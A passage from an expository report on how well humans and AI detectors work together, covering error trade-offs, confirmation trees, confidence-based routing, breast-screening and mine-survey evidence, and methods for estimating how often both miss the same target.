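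Suppose the analyst now searches first and records every suspicious tile before seeing the AI's marks. The analyst can then use the marks to add flags but not to remove any, so a missing AI mark can no longer lead them to overlook a mine. If they still accept 60 percent of the correct marks on mines they overlooked, the miss rate falls to 12.6 percent. However, they have to look at the marked tiles a second time.

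However, people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimate from ten datasets that people adopted a correct AI answer only 34 percent of the time when it contradicted their own judgement. At that rate, an analyst who searches first would miss 16.7 percent of the mines, more than one who sees the AI's answer from the start. The two orders do equally well when the analyst accepts about 42 percent of the correct marks. An organisation choosing between them therefore needs to know whether its staff are more likely to relax when the AI marks nothing or to stick with their first answer.

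If the analyst never sees the AI's answer, a fixed rule combines the two judgements, so neither tendency matters. The either-alarm rule misses only 6.35 percent of the mines, but it wrongly flags 19.75 percent of the empty tiles.

### A second person for disagreements

Berger and colleagues propose a different way to use separate judgements, the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A human and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second human breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer. Every final decision has the support of at least one person who judged the case independently of the AI.

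They compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopy, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, with gains of 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and an overall gain of about 4.5 points. It had higher sensitivity in all ten datasets and higher specificity in five.

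The gain came from the disagreements, which made up about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in about 21 of them and wrong in 13. People who received its advice mostly kept their first answer, so they ended up right in about 17.5 of the 34. The tie-breaker agreed with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right and rejected its answer in 47 percent of those where it was wrong, which gives 21 right answers.

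Following the AI in every disagreement would also have given 21. On these averages, the second person added accountability but no accuracy beyond that of the AI alone. Results varied by task, however, and in some datasets the tree beat the AI.

The tree was usually still more accurate when the AI explained its advice. In 16 further comparisons with explanations, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of recognising fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 percent of the time, so a human tie-breaker was close to guessing.

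The tie-breaker's skill mattered in the other tasks too. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the tree was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the best third of participants, depending on the first person's skill. It was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate when the tie-breaker came from the weakest third. Since the tie-breaker sees only a minority of cases, an organisation can reserve its most experienced people for this role.

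Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by pairing judgements that people had already made alone, rather than running the tree live. A real tie-breaker would know that every case they received had caused a disagreement, and might judge it differently. The tree also used more labour in the comparison, because it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. An advised human with the same amount of extra help might also have done better.

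The tree also treats the two kinds of error alike, which is a problem for detection. It takes a majority vote among the AI and two humans, so an alarm from only one of them is never enough. The next table applies the tree to the running example, where one tile in 100 holds a mine. The second analyst has the same error rates as the first, and their errors are independent within each condition.

| Invented example | Misses | False alarms | Human readings per 10,000 tiles |
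|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 15.5% | 13% | 0 |
| Analyst alone | 22% | 8% | 10,000 |
| Either-alarm rule | 6.35% | 19.75% | 10,000 |
| Confirmation tree | 14.8% | 3.0% | 11,856 |

The tree has lower rates of both kinds of error than the AI or the analyst alone, but it misses more than twice as many mines as the either-alarm rule. Leaving aside the cost of the readings, the either-alarm rule does less harm overall once a missed mine is more than about 195 times as harmful as a false alarm. The tree is therefore better suited to tasks where the two errors do similar harm, such as checking news headlines, than to mine survey.

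### High-recall and high-precision AI

Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, compared a low threshold (high recall) with a high one (high precision) for the same face detector in a study with 78 professional annotators. The annotators had to draw a box around every face in 30-second videos so that software could blur it. A face missed in a single frame can reveal who a person is, so misses matter more than unnecessary boxes.

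A third of the annotators worked without AI. Another third corrected boxes from a "restrained" AI, which kept only detections with a confidence of at least 0.8. The rest corrected boxes from a "zealous" AI, which included all detections with a confidence of at least 0.01. On a measure that combines recall and precision, the zealous AI's boxes scored 90.9 percent before correction and the restrained AI's scored 93.4 percent. The annotators raised both to about 97 percent, while those without AI reached 94.5 percent.

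Annotators took 1.05 hours per video without AI, 0.91 hours with the restrained AI and 0.73 hours with the zealous AI. Those using the zealous AI also missed significantly fewer faces than those using the restrained AI.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the work needed to fix each kind of error. Software links the boxes on one face across frames, so an annotator can delete a false series with two clicks. To add a missing face, the annotator has to draw a box and adjust its position and size through many frames. Each face the AI finds therefore saves a lot of work, and extra false boxes add little. In videos with about one face per frame, where the annotation tool already made drawing easy, the AI saved no significant time.

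After two to three weeks, the researchers took the AI away and gave everyone 12 more videos. Annotators who had worked with the restrained AI were slower than the other two groups, mainly because the novices among them had slowed down. They also missed more faces than those who had worked with the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that these annotators had come to accept the restrained AI's incomplete boxes as the standard for good work.

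This experiment varied more than the threshold. The zealous AI also had software that removed duplicate boxes and very short appearances, both of which had annoyed annotators in pilot tests. Some of its advantage may come from that software. Faces are also common and easy to recognise, unlike mines or early cancers.

### Matching the threshold to the user

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, changed the balance of errors while holding the AI's accuracy at 75 percent. Their 58 participants were players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by checking videos of mouse brains for stalled blood vessels, those in which blood has stopped flowing. Participants judged 40 videos alone and later 40 with a simulated AI. Half the videos in each set showed a stall.

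| Simulated AI | AI's sensitivity | AI's specificity | Users' sensitivity, alone and with AI | Users' specificity, alone and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 57% → 66% | 75% → 79% |
| Prone to misses | 55% | 95% | 56% → 60% | 75% → 84% |
| Prone to false alarms | 95% | 55% | 59% → 72% | 77% → 81% |

Working alone, the players were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. The AI prone to false alarms was good at recognising stalled vessels, and it raised the players' sensitivity most. Their specificity did not fall, although this AI wrongly flagged 45 percent of the flowing vessels. Players overruled it in 68 percent of its errors, but overruled the AI prone to misses in only 48 percent.

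How much the AI helped depended on the player's skill. Its setting mattered most for the 33 players of intermediate skill. Those who worked with the version prone to false alarms improved from 70 to 80 percent accuracy, while those who worked with the other two versions gained about four points, which could be due to chance. The 16 weakest players improved with every version but remained less accurate than the AI, which scored 75 percent. The nine best players stayed at 88 percent with every version.

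Only eight middling players used the AI prone to false alarms, and across all 58 players the three versions did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy. The balanced AI is also a weaker detector than the other two, although all three are equally accurate. Its d′, the signal detection measure of discrimination, is 1.35, compared with 1.77 for the others. The fairer comparison is between the two unbalanced versions, which have the same d′ but swapped miss and false-alarm rates.

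### When a false alarm is easier to correct than a miss

Both experiments support a low threshold for the AI, probably because a flag shows a person where to look. The person can reject a false flag by judging one place, but has to search everything the AI left unmarked to find a target it missed. Several players told Inkpen and colleagues that they replayed a video when the AI reported a stall they had not seen.

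This advantage depends on whether the person can settle the question by looking. A face is obvious once someone points to it, but a faint shadow on a mammogram may stay ambiguous. In the study by Taib and colleagues, radiologists wrongly flagged many healthy cases with or without the AI's marks. If only a biopsy or an excavation can settle the question, a false alarm is expensive to correct.

The rarity of targets also affects how much extra checking a lower threshold creates. In the invented example, where one tile in 100 was mined, lowering the AI's threshold on clear ground from 1.46 to 0.48 gave the analyst roughly 375 more tiles to check for each additional mine flagged. An annotator of crowded videos, where targets are common, would have far fewer extra checks per additional target.

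### Automating the confident cases

If an AI gives probabilities, an organisation can send people only the uncertain cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by asking members of the public to classify statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. Participants could search the web, but the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access. The researchers first *calibrated* the AI's estimates, so that about 70 percent of the statements it rated 0.7 were true.

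The method depends on one curve, V(x), which gives the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see an AI estimate of x. Software that follows the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is lower than that probability, the organisation should automate the case.

In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost exactly matching the AI alone, but how they compared with the AI depended on its estimate. When the estimate was 0.5, people were right 62 percent of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than chance. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated 0.5.

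Agarwal and colleagues then tested several arrangements on new participants.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Software decides confident cases, people judge the rest without the AI | 74.7% |
| Software decides confident cases, people judge the rest and see the estimate | 74.9% |

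Dividing the cases helped more than showing people the AI's estimate. The last two arrangements are statistically indistinguishable because an estimate near 0.5 gives a person very little information, and software has already decided the cases with informative estimates. However, both arrangements beat the AI alone by less than two points, and the participants had no fact-checking training.

The experiment counted every error equally. With unequal costs, the uncertain cases are no longer those near 0.5. Suppose, for clear ground in the running example, that a missed mine costs 99 times as much as a false alarm and that a reading by the analyst costs a twentieth of a false alarm. For a tile with a probability x of holding a mine, the expected costs, in units of one false alarm, are:

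- **Pass without review:** 99x
- **Flag without review:** 1 − x
- **Send to the analyst:** 99x × 0.10 + (1 − x) × 0.05 + 0.05

Passing a tile is best when x is below about 1 in 900, and flagging it is best when x is above 8.3 percent. The analyst should see the tiles in between. If one tile in 100 holds a mine, the analyst sees about 22 percent of the tiles on clear ground. The pair then misses 3.6 percent of the mines there and raises false alarms on 2.5 percent of the empty tiles. With its best single threshold and no analyst, the AI had a rate of 7.2 percent for both kinds of error. On obscured ground, by the same calculation, the analyst sees about 45 percent of the tiles, but the pair still misses 27 percent of the mines because neither the AI nor the analyst can distinguish mined tiles from empty ones well there.

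Routing fails when the AI is confident and wrong, because nobody then checks the case. The AI's probabilities also have to be accurate where it is used, and detectors can lose much of their accuracy at an unfamiliar site. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports results from Norwegian breast screening. One version of an AI gave its highest score, 10, to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5 percent of those that came to light between screenings. A programme that sent radiologists only the mammograms with a score of 10 would probably still find most of the cancers they already find, but lose the chance to find many that they miss.

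### Where to put a second human

A second analyst can join the pair on some tiles. Suppose this analyst has the same error rates as the original one and makes independent errors within each condition, and that any one alarm flags a tile. The second analyst would cut the joint miss rate from 20 to 10 percent on obscured tiles, or from 0.5 to 0.05 percent on clear tiles. The improvement on clear tiles is proportionally larger, but the rate there was already tiny.

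| Invented example | Misses | False alarms | Extra readings per 10,000 tiles | Extra mines found, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second analyst | 6.35% | 19.75% | 0 | – |
| Second analyst on obscured tiles | 3.35% | 22.8% | 3,000 | 3.0 |
| Second analyst on clear tiles | 6.0% | 22.7% | 7,000 | 0.3 |

Both assignments add about 300 false alarms. Finding each extra mine takes about 1,000 readings on obscured ground and about 22,000 on clear ground. On obscured ground, the second analyst can skip tiles that are already flagged, because they stay flagged whatever the second reading finds. This cuts the work by a third, to about 2,030 tiles, without changing the result.

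Two analysts looking at the same photograph are unlikely to make fully independent errors. In the earlier variant where half the mines on obscured ground lay under thick cover, the detector and one analyst together missed 8.6 percent of all mines. A second analyst on the obscured tiles would reduce this to 6.35 percent, a gain of about 2.3 points instead of 3. The mines still missed would mostly be those under thick cover, where a different sensor may help more than another analyst.

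### Extra readers in breast screening

Breast screening has long used two human readers. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, many programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read each mammogram independently. A consensus conference or another expert may then settle the result. This is expensive because most images show no cancer and there are too few radiologists.

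The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists also had the AI's output to help them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every case without AI.

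The trial's main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines these as cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Their rate is the closest measure a screening programme has of how many cancers it misses, although some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening.

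| MASAI | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), which reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the sensitivity and specificity. The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 percent.

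The AI arrangement was *non-inferior*, meaning that the trial ruled out an increase in interval cancers larger than a preset margin, but the trial did not establish a decrease. With 53,000 women in each group, the difference of 0.21 per 1,000 amounts to about 11 women, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the 12 percent fall nonsignificant.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared as interval cancers in the follow-up period. Later screening would have found some of them, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel takes the more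 favourable view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI gives good evidence that this arrangement can replace having two radiologists read every woman's mammogram in a screening programme like Sweden's. The trial tested the routing and the AI's support for radiologists together, so it cannot show which of them helped. It also tested only one AI product in one country.

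The German PRAIM study was much larger but did not assign women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives its results for 463,094 women. With AI, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers and recalled 37.4 women for further tests per 1,000 screened. Without it, they detected 5.7 cancers and recalled 38.3 women. Subtracting the cancers from the recalls leaves about 30.7 false alarms per 1,000 with AI and 32.6 without it. Screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms, but the women or the radiologists in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The figures also exclude interval cancers, so we cannot tell from them how many cancers radiologists missed in each group.

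In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists did not see the AI's results, and a case with a high AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This is the either-alarm rule followed by a discussion. Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI multiplied the number of cancers found by 1.04 (95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, a single radiologist found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of MASAI and these two studies but advises against using the average because the studies addressed different questions. The study whose arrangement matches a programme's own is a better guide for that programme.

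### AI-assisted mine survey in Ukraine

No trial of this kind has been done in mine survey. In Kyaw Lin Htut's comparison of two survey teams, the team with AI confirmed hazardous areas on a larger share of its land, but working-time records suggest a possible reason for this besides the AI.

| Norwegian People's Aid, six weeks | Team with AI | Team without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-hours | 326 | 323.5 |
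| Villages or sites covered | 4 | 11 |
| Land covered | 80 hectares | 109 hectares |
| Person-hours flying drones | 27 | 13.5 |
| Person-hours analysing drone images | 46 | 44.5 |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Size of these areas | 3.9 hectares | 1.9 hectares |

The team with AI flew 2.7 times as many hours per hectare as the team without it, and confirmed 2.85 times as large a share of its land as hazardous. More flying may have revealed more evidence, or more evidence on the ground may have led the team to fly more. Either way, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the extra flights.

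Kyaw Lin Htut concludes that the AI did not make surveys faster overall, and the total hours support this. But the team with AI spent 1.7 hours analyzing images for every hour of flying, while the team without it spent 3.3 hours. The AI may therefore have sped up image analysis, and the team may have used the time saved to analyze more images. This is only a possibility, because each group had just one team.

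The organisation's records for one year suggest a larger benefit from the AI, but they may overstate it. Teams used the AI at 13.4 percent of sites, and those sites accounted for 76.4 percent of all the land the organisation confirmed as hazardous. If teams were more likely to fly drones and run the AI where they already suspected mines, the figures would look like this even if the AI found nothing new. The records also count some areas twice because clearance teams reran the AI on land that survey teams had already mapped. In September 2024, the area attributed to the AI was larger than the total for all surveys.

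### Getting the verdict to those who respond

In all these arrangements, someone has to act on the final decision, so it must reach them in time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a school uses cameras to detect guns, and a trained reviewer correctly rejects 95 of every 100 false alarms. If the system alerts the reviewer and the police at the same time, the police stay away only if the reviewer's cancellation reaches them in time. If one in ten cancellations doesn't arrive in time, officers respond to 14.5 of every 100 false alarms instead of 5. Even if the reviewer were trained to reject 99, officers would still respond to 10.9.

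The organisation could instead alert the police only after the reviewer has confirmed a gun. If the reviewer's message is then lost, the police don't respond to a real gun, whereas in the other design a lost message could send armed officers to a harmless student. Every real alarm also has to wait for the review. The choice depends on how fast the reviewer works and how often messages fail, so a test of the detector and reviewer together has to include how the reviewer's decision reaches the people who respond.

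The same weakness can arise in mine survey. Staff at Norwegian People's Aid can export the reviewed points to mapping software. If someone exported the points before the review was complete, a clearance team could receive a map that included points the reviewer later removed or lacked a mine the reviewer later added.

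## Estimating the reliability of the pair

The running example uses invented error rates, but a real organisation has to measure its own, and the joint miss rate is the hardest to measure. Suppose it tests the AI on one set of mined tiles and the analyst on another, and finds miss rates of 15.5 and 22 percent. The joint miss rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 15.5 percent. To measure it, the organisation has to test both on the same tiles and record which mines each one missed, not just how many. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit that compares the errors of clinicians and language models case by case, and notes that current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require one.

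### Testing both on the same cases

In a paired test, the AI and the analyst judge the same cases, and the testers know which ones contain a target. For each case they record the condition and both answers. With 1,000 mined tiles, the running example would on average give these counts:

| Invented example | Clear | Obscured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find the mine | 598.5 | 90 | 688.5 |
| Only the AI finds it | 66.5 | 90 | 156.5 |
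| Only the analyst finds it | 31.5 | 60 | 91.5 |
| Neither finds it | 3.5 | 60 | 63.5 |

A second set of empty tiles gives the false alarms in the same way.

The locations of the targets must be known from a source other than the two detectors. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's mammography AI with British readers on the mammograms of 115,973 women. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3 percent when only cancers found at screening were counted. But the human readers had found all of those cancers, so none could be a joint miss. The researchers therefore followed the women for 39 months and added 1,125 cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one, which lowered the AI's sensitivity to 54.1 percent.

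The AI had flagged about a quarter of the added cancers. Neither the AI nor the screening programme caught the other roughly 840 at the time, which is 42 percent of all the cancers. Many of these were probably not yet visible, so the joint miss rate is above zero but below 42 percent.

The test also has to follow the procedure that the organisation will use. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced one of two human readers with the same AI and had 22 readers work in pairs to settle the cases that needed arbitration. Before arbitration, the human or the AI had flagged 65.4 percent of the cancers, again counting those that appeared later. After arbitration, 49.2 percent were still flagged, while specificity had risen from 88.2 to 96.8 percent. An organisation that estimated the sensitivity of the whole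 procedure by applying the either-alarm rule to the first two answers would have greatly overestimated it.

The arbitrators rejected 93 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84. A paired test should therefore record the location of each mark as well as the answer.

### Reweighting to a new condition profile

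Testers can choose how many cases to include from each condition, because they can correct for the choice afterwards. If p(c) is the share of targets that fall under condition c in the field, then

joint miss rate in the field = Σ p(c) × joint miss rate measured in condition c

Suppose the test has 500 clear and 500 obscured mines. On average, the pair jointly misses 2.5 of the clear mines and 100 of the obscured ones, or 10.25 percent of the total. Weighting the two miss rates, 0.5 percent and 20 percent, by 0.7 and 0.3 gives the correct 6.35 percent for the original field. For a field where 70 percent of the mines are obscured, the same two rates give 14.15 percent.

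The method assumes that "obscured" means the same thing in the test and in the field. In the variant where thick cover was much harder than thin, the pair jointly missed 2.5 percent of mines under thin cover and 52.5 percent under thick. A test with equal numbers of mines under each would give a joint miss rate of 27.5 percent for obscured ground. If four-fifths of the obscured mines in the field lie under thick cover, the true rate is 42.5 percent. It is safe to apply test rates to the field if all the cases in a class are equally difficult, but Strigini and colleagues expect this will often be hard to establish.

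Reweighting also fails if people behave differently in the field than in the test. Most tests contain far more targets than ordinary work does, because a test with realistically rare targets would take too long. At a prevalence of 1 percent, showing each student the 90 or so forbidden items in Zhou's baggage experiment would require 9,000 images, or more than 22 hours at nine seconds each. But people miss more targets when targets are rare, and the condition profile does not capture that change.

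The running example illustrates how large the error could be. If rarity raised the analyst's threshold by 0.95 standard deviations, the rise estimated for the volunteers of Wolfe and colleagues, the analyst's miss rate would go from 10 to 37 percent on clear ground and from 50 to 83 percent on obscured ground. The joint miss rate would be 11.2 percent instead of 6.35. This is only an illustration, because those volunteers were not trained analysts. Strigini and colleagues suggest calculating a range of results from the range of changes seen in similar tasks.

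### How many targets a test needs

Suppose an organisation wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the pair jointly misses fewer than 1 percent of targets. The easiest evidence to interpret is a test with no joint misses. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of no joint misses in n targets would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. At a prevalence of 1 percent, finding 299 targets takes about 30,000 ordinary cases.

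The count applies to each condition separately, because 299 successes on clear ground are not evidence of reliability on obscured ground. If 30 percent of mined tiles are obscured, an organisation relying on ordinary cases would need about 100,000 tiles to collect 299 obscured mines. Even a pair that meets the requirement may not get through 299 mines without a joint miss. On clear ground in the running example, the true joint miss rate is 0.5 percent, yet the pair would succeed only 22 percent of the time. Allowing one joint miss raises the required number of mines to 473.

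Most existing tests are much smaller. A pair that found all 27 munitions in the main test area of the United Nations trial in Ukraine could still have a joint miss rate of up to 10.5 percent. Warren and colleagues analysed the records of 45,602 women, but 25 of their 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points, a much looser standard, takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

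Adding analysts to a test does not make up for having too few targets. If ten analysts each judge the same 30 mines, the test produces 300 answers, but all ten analysts may miss the same mine because it is almost invisible in the photograph. We can learn from the results how analysts differ on those 30 mines, but little about other mines.

### Uncertainty in the error correlation

The error correlation is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the few targets that both detectors miss. Suppose a test on 100 clear mines produces one joint miss. The 95 percent confidence interval for the joint miss rate then runs from 0.03 to 5.4 percent. If the individual miss rates are known to be 5 and 10 percent, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.69, which is almost the whole mathematically possible range. With five joint misses among 1,000 clear mines, the range narrows to between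 −0.05 and 0.10.

Real paired data can be just as sparse. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covers 95 cancers. The AI missed eight of them, and 15 were missed by at least one human first reader. If a single reader had missed all 15, independently of the AI, we would expect 1.3 joint misses. Adding or removing one joint miss would change the estimated correlation by about 0.10, so two extra joint misses arising by chance could make independent detectors look clearly dependent.

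Larger test sets give more precise estimates of the correlation. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence, compares people with four AI models on 999 images. The correlation between human and AI correctness ranged from 0.26 to 0.34 across the models, and each figure is uncertain by only about 0.06 either way. In mine detection, however, the correlation for misses can be estimated only from tiles that contain mines, and 999 tiles at field prevalence would include about ten of them.

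For most decisions, the joint miss rate with its confidence interval is more useful than the correlation. It shows, without any conversion, how often the detector and the evaluator could both miss the same case.

### Why field data hide joint misses

In ordinary operation, an organisation can fill in the first three rows of the paired table by investigating every flag, but not the last row, because nobody investigates a tile that both detectors pass.

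Comparing the two answers does not help either. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026), which examines medical AI systems that combine an image-retrieval tool with a reasoning model, points out that with only two possible answers, two wrong answers always agree. A check for disagreements therefore catches this share of the cases with at least one error:

share caught = cases where exactly one errs / cases where at least one errs

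In the running example, the detector, the evaluator or both miss 311.5 mined tiles. The check catches the 248 that only one of them missed, or 80 percent, and none of the 63.5 that both missed. With an error correlation of 0.3 within each condition, the share caught falls to 64 percent. The number of disagreements also falls, so the pair would look more dependable in its own records.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes such a check in live use. Human readers judged every mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against recalling a woman but the AI had flagged her, two or three senior readers looked at her mammogram again. This design keeps the two judgements separate and can catch some cancers that the human readers miss, but a woman flagged by neither the readers nor the AI still gets no further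 examination.

### Estimating the unseen misses

*Capture–recapture* is a way to estimate the missing row from the other three. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are absent from two registers, as in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*. If the AI finds 88 percent of the mines that the analyst finds, the method assumes that it finds 88 percent of all mines. This gives

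estimated total = found by AI × found by analyst / found by both

In the running example, the AI finds 845 of the 1,000 mines, the analyst finds 780, and both find 688.5 on average. The estimate is 845 × 780 / 688.5, or 957. Between them they have found 936.5, so the method puts the number missed by both at 21, when the truth is 63.5. (The Belgian study uses a version called Chapman's formula, which adds one to each count to correct for small samples. It also gives 957.)

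The estimate is too low because the mines the analyst finds are mostly on clear ground, where the AI does well too. The AI finds 88 percent of those mines but only 84.5 percent of all mines. Applying the formula to each condition separately removes the problem:

- **Clear:** 665 × 630 / 598.5 = 700
- **Obscured:** 180 × 150 / 90 = 300

The total is now the correct 1,000 if errors are independent within each condition. Otherwise, the estimate can again be far too low.

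| Invented example, 1,000 mines | Estimated number missed by both | True number |
|---|---|---|
| All ground together | 21 | 63.5 |
| By condition, independent errors | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| By condition, error correlation of 0.3 | 25 | 99 |
| By condition, analyst sees the AI's marks | 10 | 91 |

The last row uses the analyst from the earlier example who could see the AI's output. Following the AI's marks makes the two agree more often, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many mines remain. An organisation can therefore use capture–recapture only on judgements the analyst made before seeing the AI's output. It also has to confirm first that the flagged objects are mines, or stones that both the AI and the analyst marked will count as mines found twice.

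Cancer registries face the same difficulty. *Data quality in population-based cancer registration* warns that the method overstates how complete a registry is when its sources depend on each other, as death certificates and post-mortem reports do. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, three sources together listed 787 breast cancers. A model that treated every cancer as equally easy to find implied about three unlisted cancers, while one that let this vary implied 27. The study's overall estimate followed the first model, but the estimated number of unlisted cancers depended heavily on what was assumed about how easy they were to find.

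In a mine survey, a low capture–recapture estimate is therefore weak evidence of safety. If any dependence between the detector's and the evaluator's errors is likely to be positive, the estimate is better treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to search the ground again.

### Planted targets

An organisation can keep testing during ordinary work by planting targets whose location it knows. Many airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately whether the threat was planted. This is closer to field conditions than a laboratory test, but the planted items raise the prevalence of threats, which may improve the performance being measured.

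Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software planted an item in 2.9 percent of bags. About 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first impression. A reliability of 0.9 is preferable for decisions about individuals, and reaching it took 357 to 728 items per half-year.

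The scores also predicted who would do well in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners found only 79 percent of those items, a lower percentage than for the planted images. Scores on the planted images are therefore more useful for ranking screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

One reason may be that some planted images are too easy. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 such images. About one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at a different angle from everything around it. They estimated that this raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. The choice of bag mattered much more, as detection was about ten points lower when they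 excluded bags with simple contents. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. An airport that records how cluttered each bag is could correct for this by reweighting its results.

The scores in the airport study come from screeners working without automated explosive detection, and they do not include false alarms. To test a human–AI pair, the software would have to insert the threat before the AI analyses the image. Otherwise the AI could never mark the threat, and the test would measure only how well screeners find unmarked threats. Tests with planted targets also cannot show how the pair handles a kind of weapon or mine that is missing from the library.

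### Targets found later

Some missed targets are found later. In breast screening they appear as interval cancers, which, unlike planted targets, are real cases from the screened population. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025) describes their rate as a key indicator of a programme's quality.

Interval-cancer rates are slow to measure, and the estimates are imprecise. The MASAI trial finished enrolling women in December 2022 and followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the result in January 2026. By the time such a result is published, a programme may be using different software. Even with almost 106,000 women, the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything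 from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth.

Radiologists can separate reading errors from interval cancers that were not yet visible by looking back at the earlier images. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (2024), two radiologists examined 729 cancers in women whose previous mammogram two readers had passed as normal. They sorted the cancers into three groups: those that had been visible but missed, those with signs too slight to act on, and those that were invisible even in hindsight. Only the first group clearly consists of joint misses by the two readers. The sorting involves judgement, because a shadow is easier to recognise once someone knows a cancer grew there.

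Counting only interval cancers also leaves out missed cancers found at the next screening. Kelly and colleagues' data included 789 such missed cancers and only 336 interval cancers. Local records of interval cancers were also incomplete, so the researchers had to add known cases to bring each service up to its nationally reported rate.

Later discovery works less well for mines. If a survey team declares land clear, that land may never be searched again, and years without an accident could mean either that there were no mines or that nobody stepped on one.

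### Watching for changes in conditions

An organisation can monitor its condition profile without knowing where any target is. If the obscured share of the ground rises from 30 to 50 percent, the joint miss rate in the running example rises from 6.35 to 10.25 percent. A sample of 1,000 tiles measures the obscured share to within about three percentage points, so the change would be obvious within one survey. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the rise in joint misses directly, the organisation would need about 350 mines in known positions.

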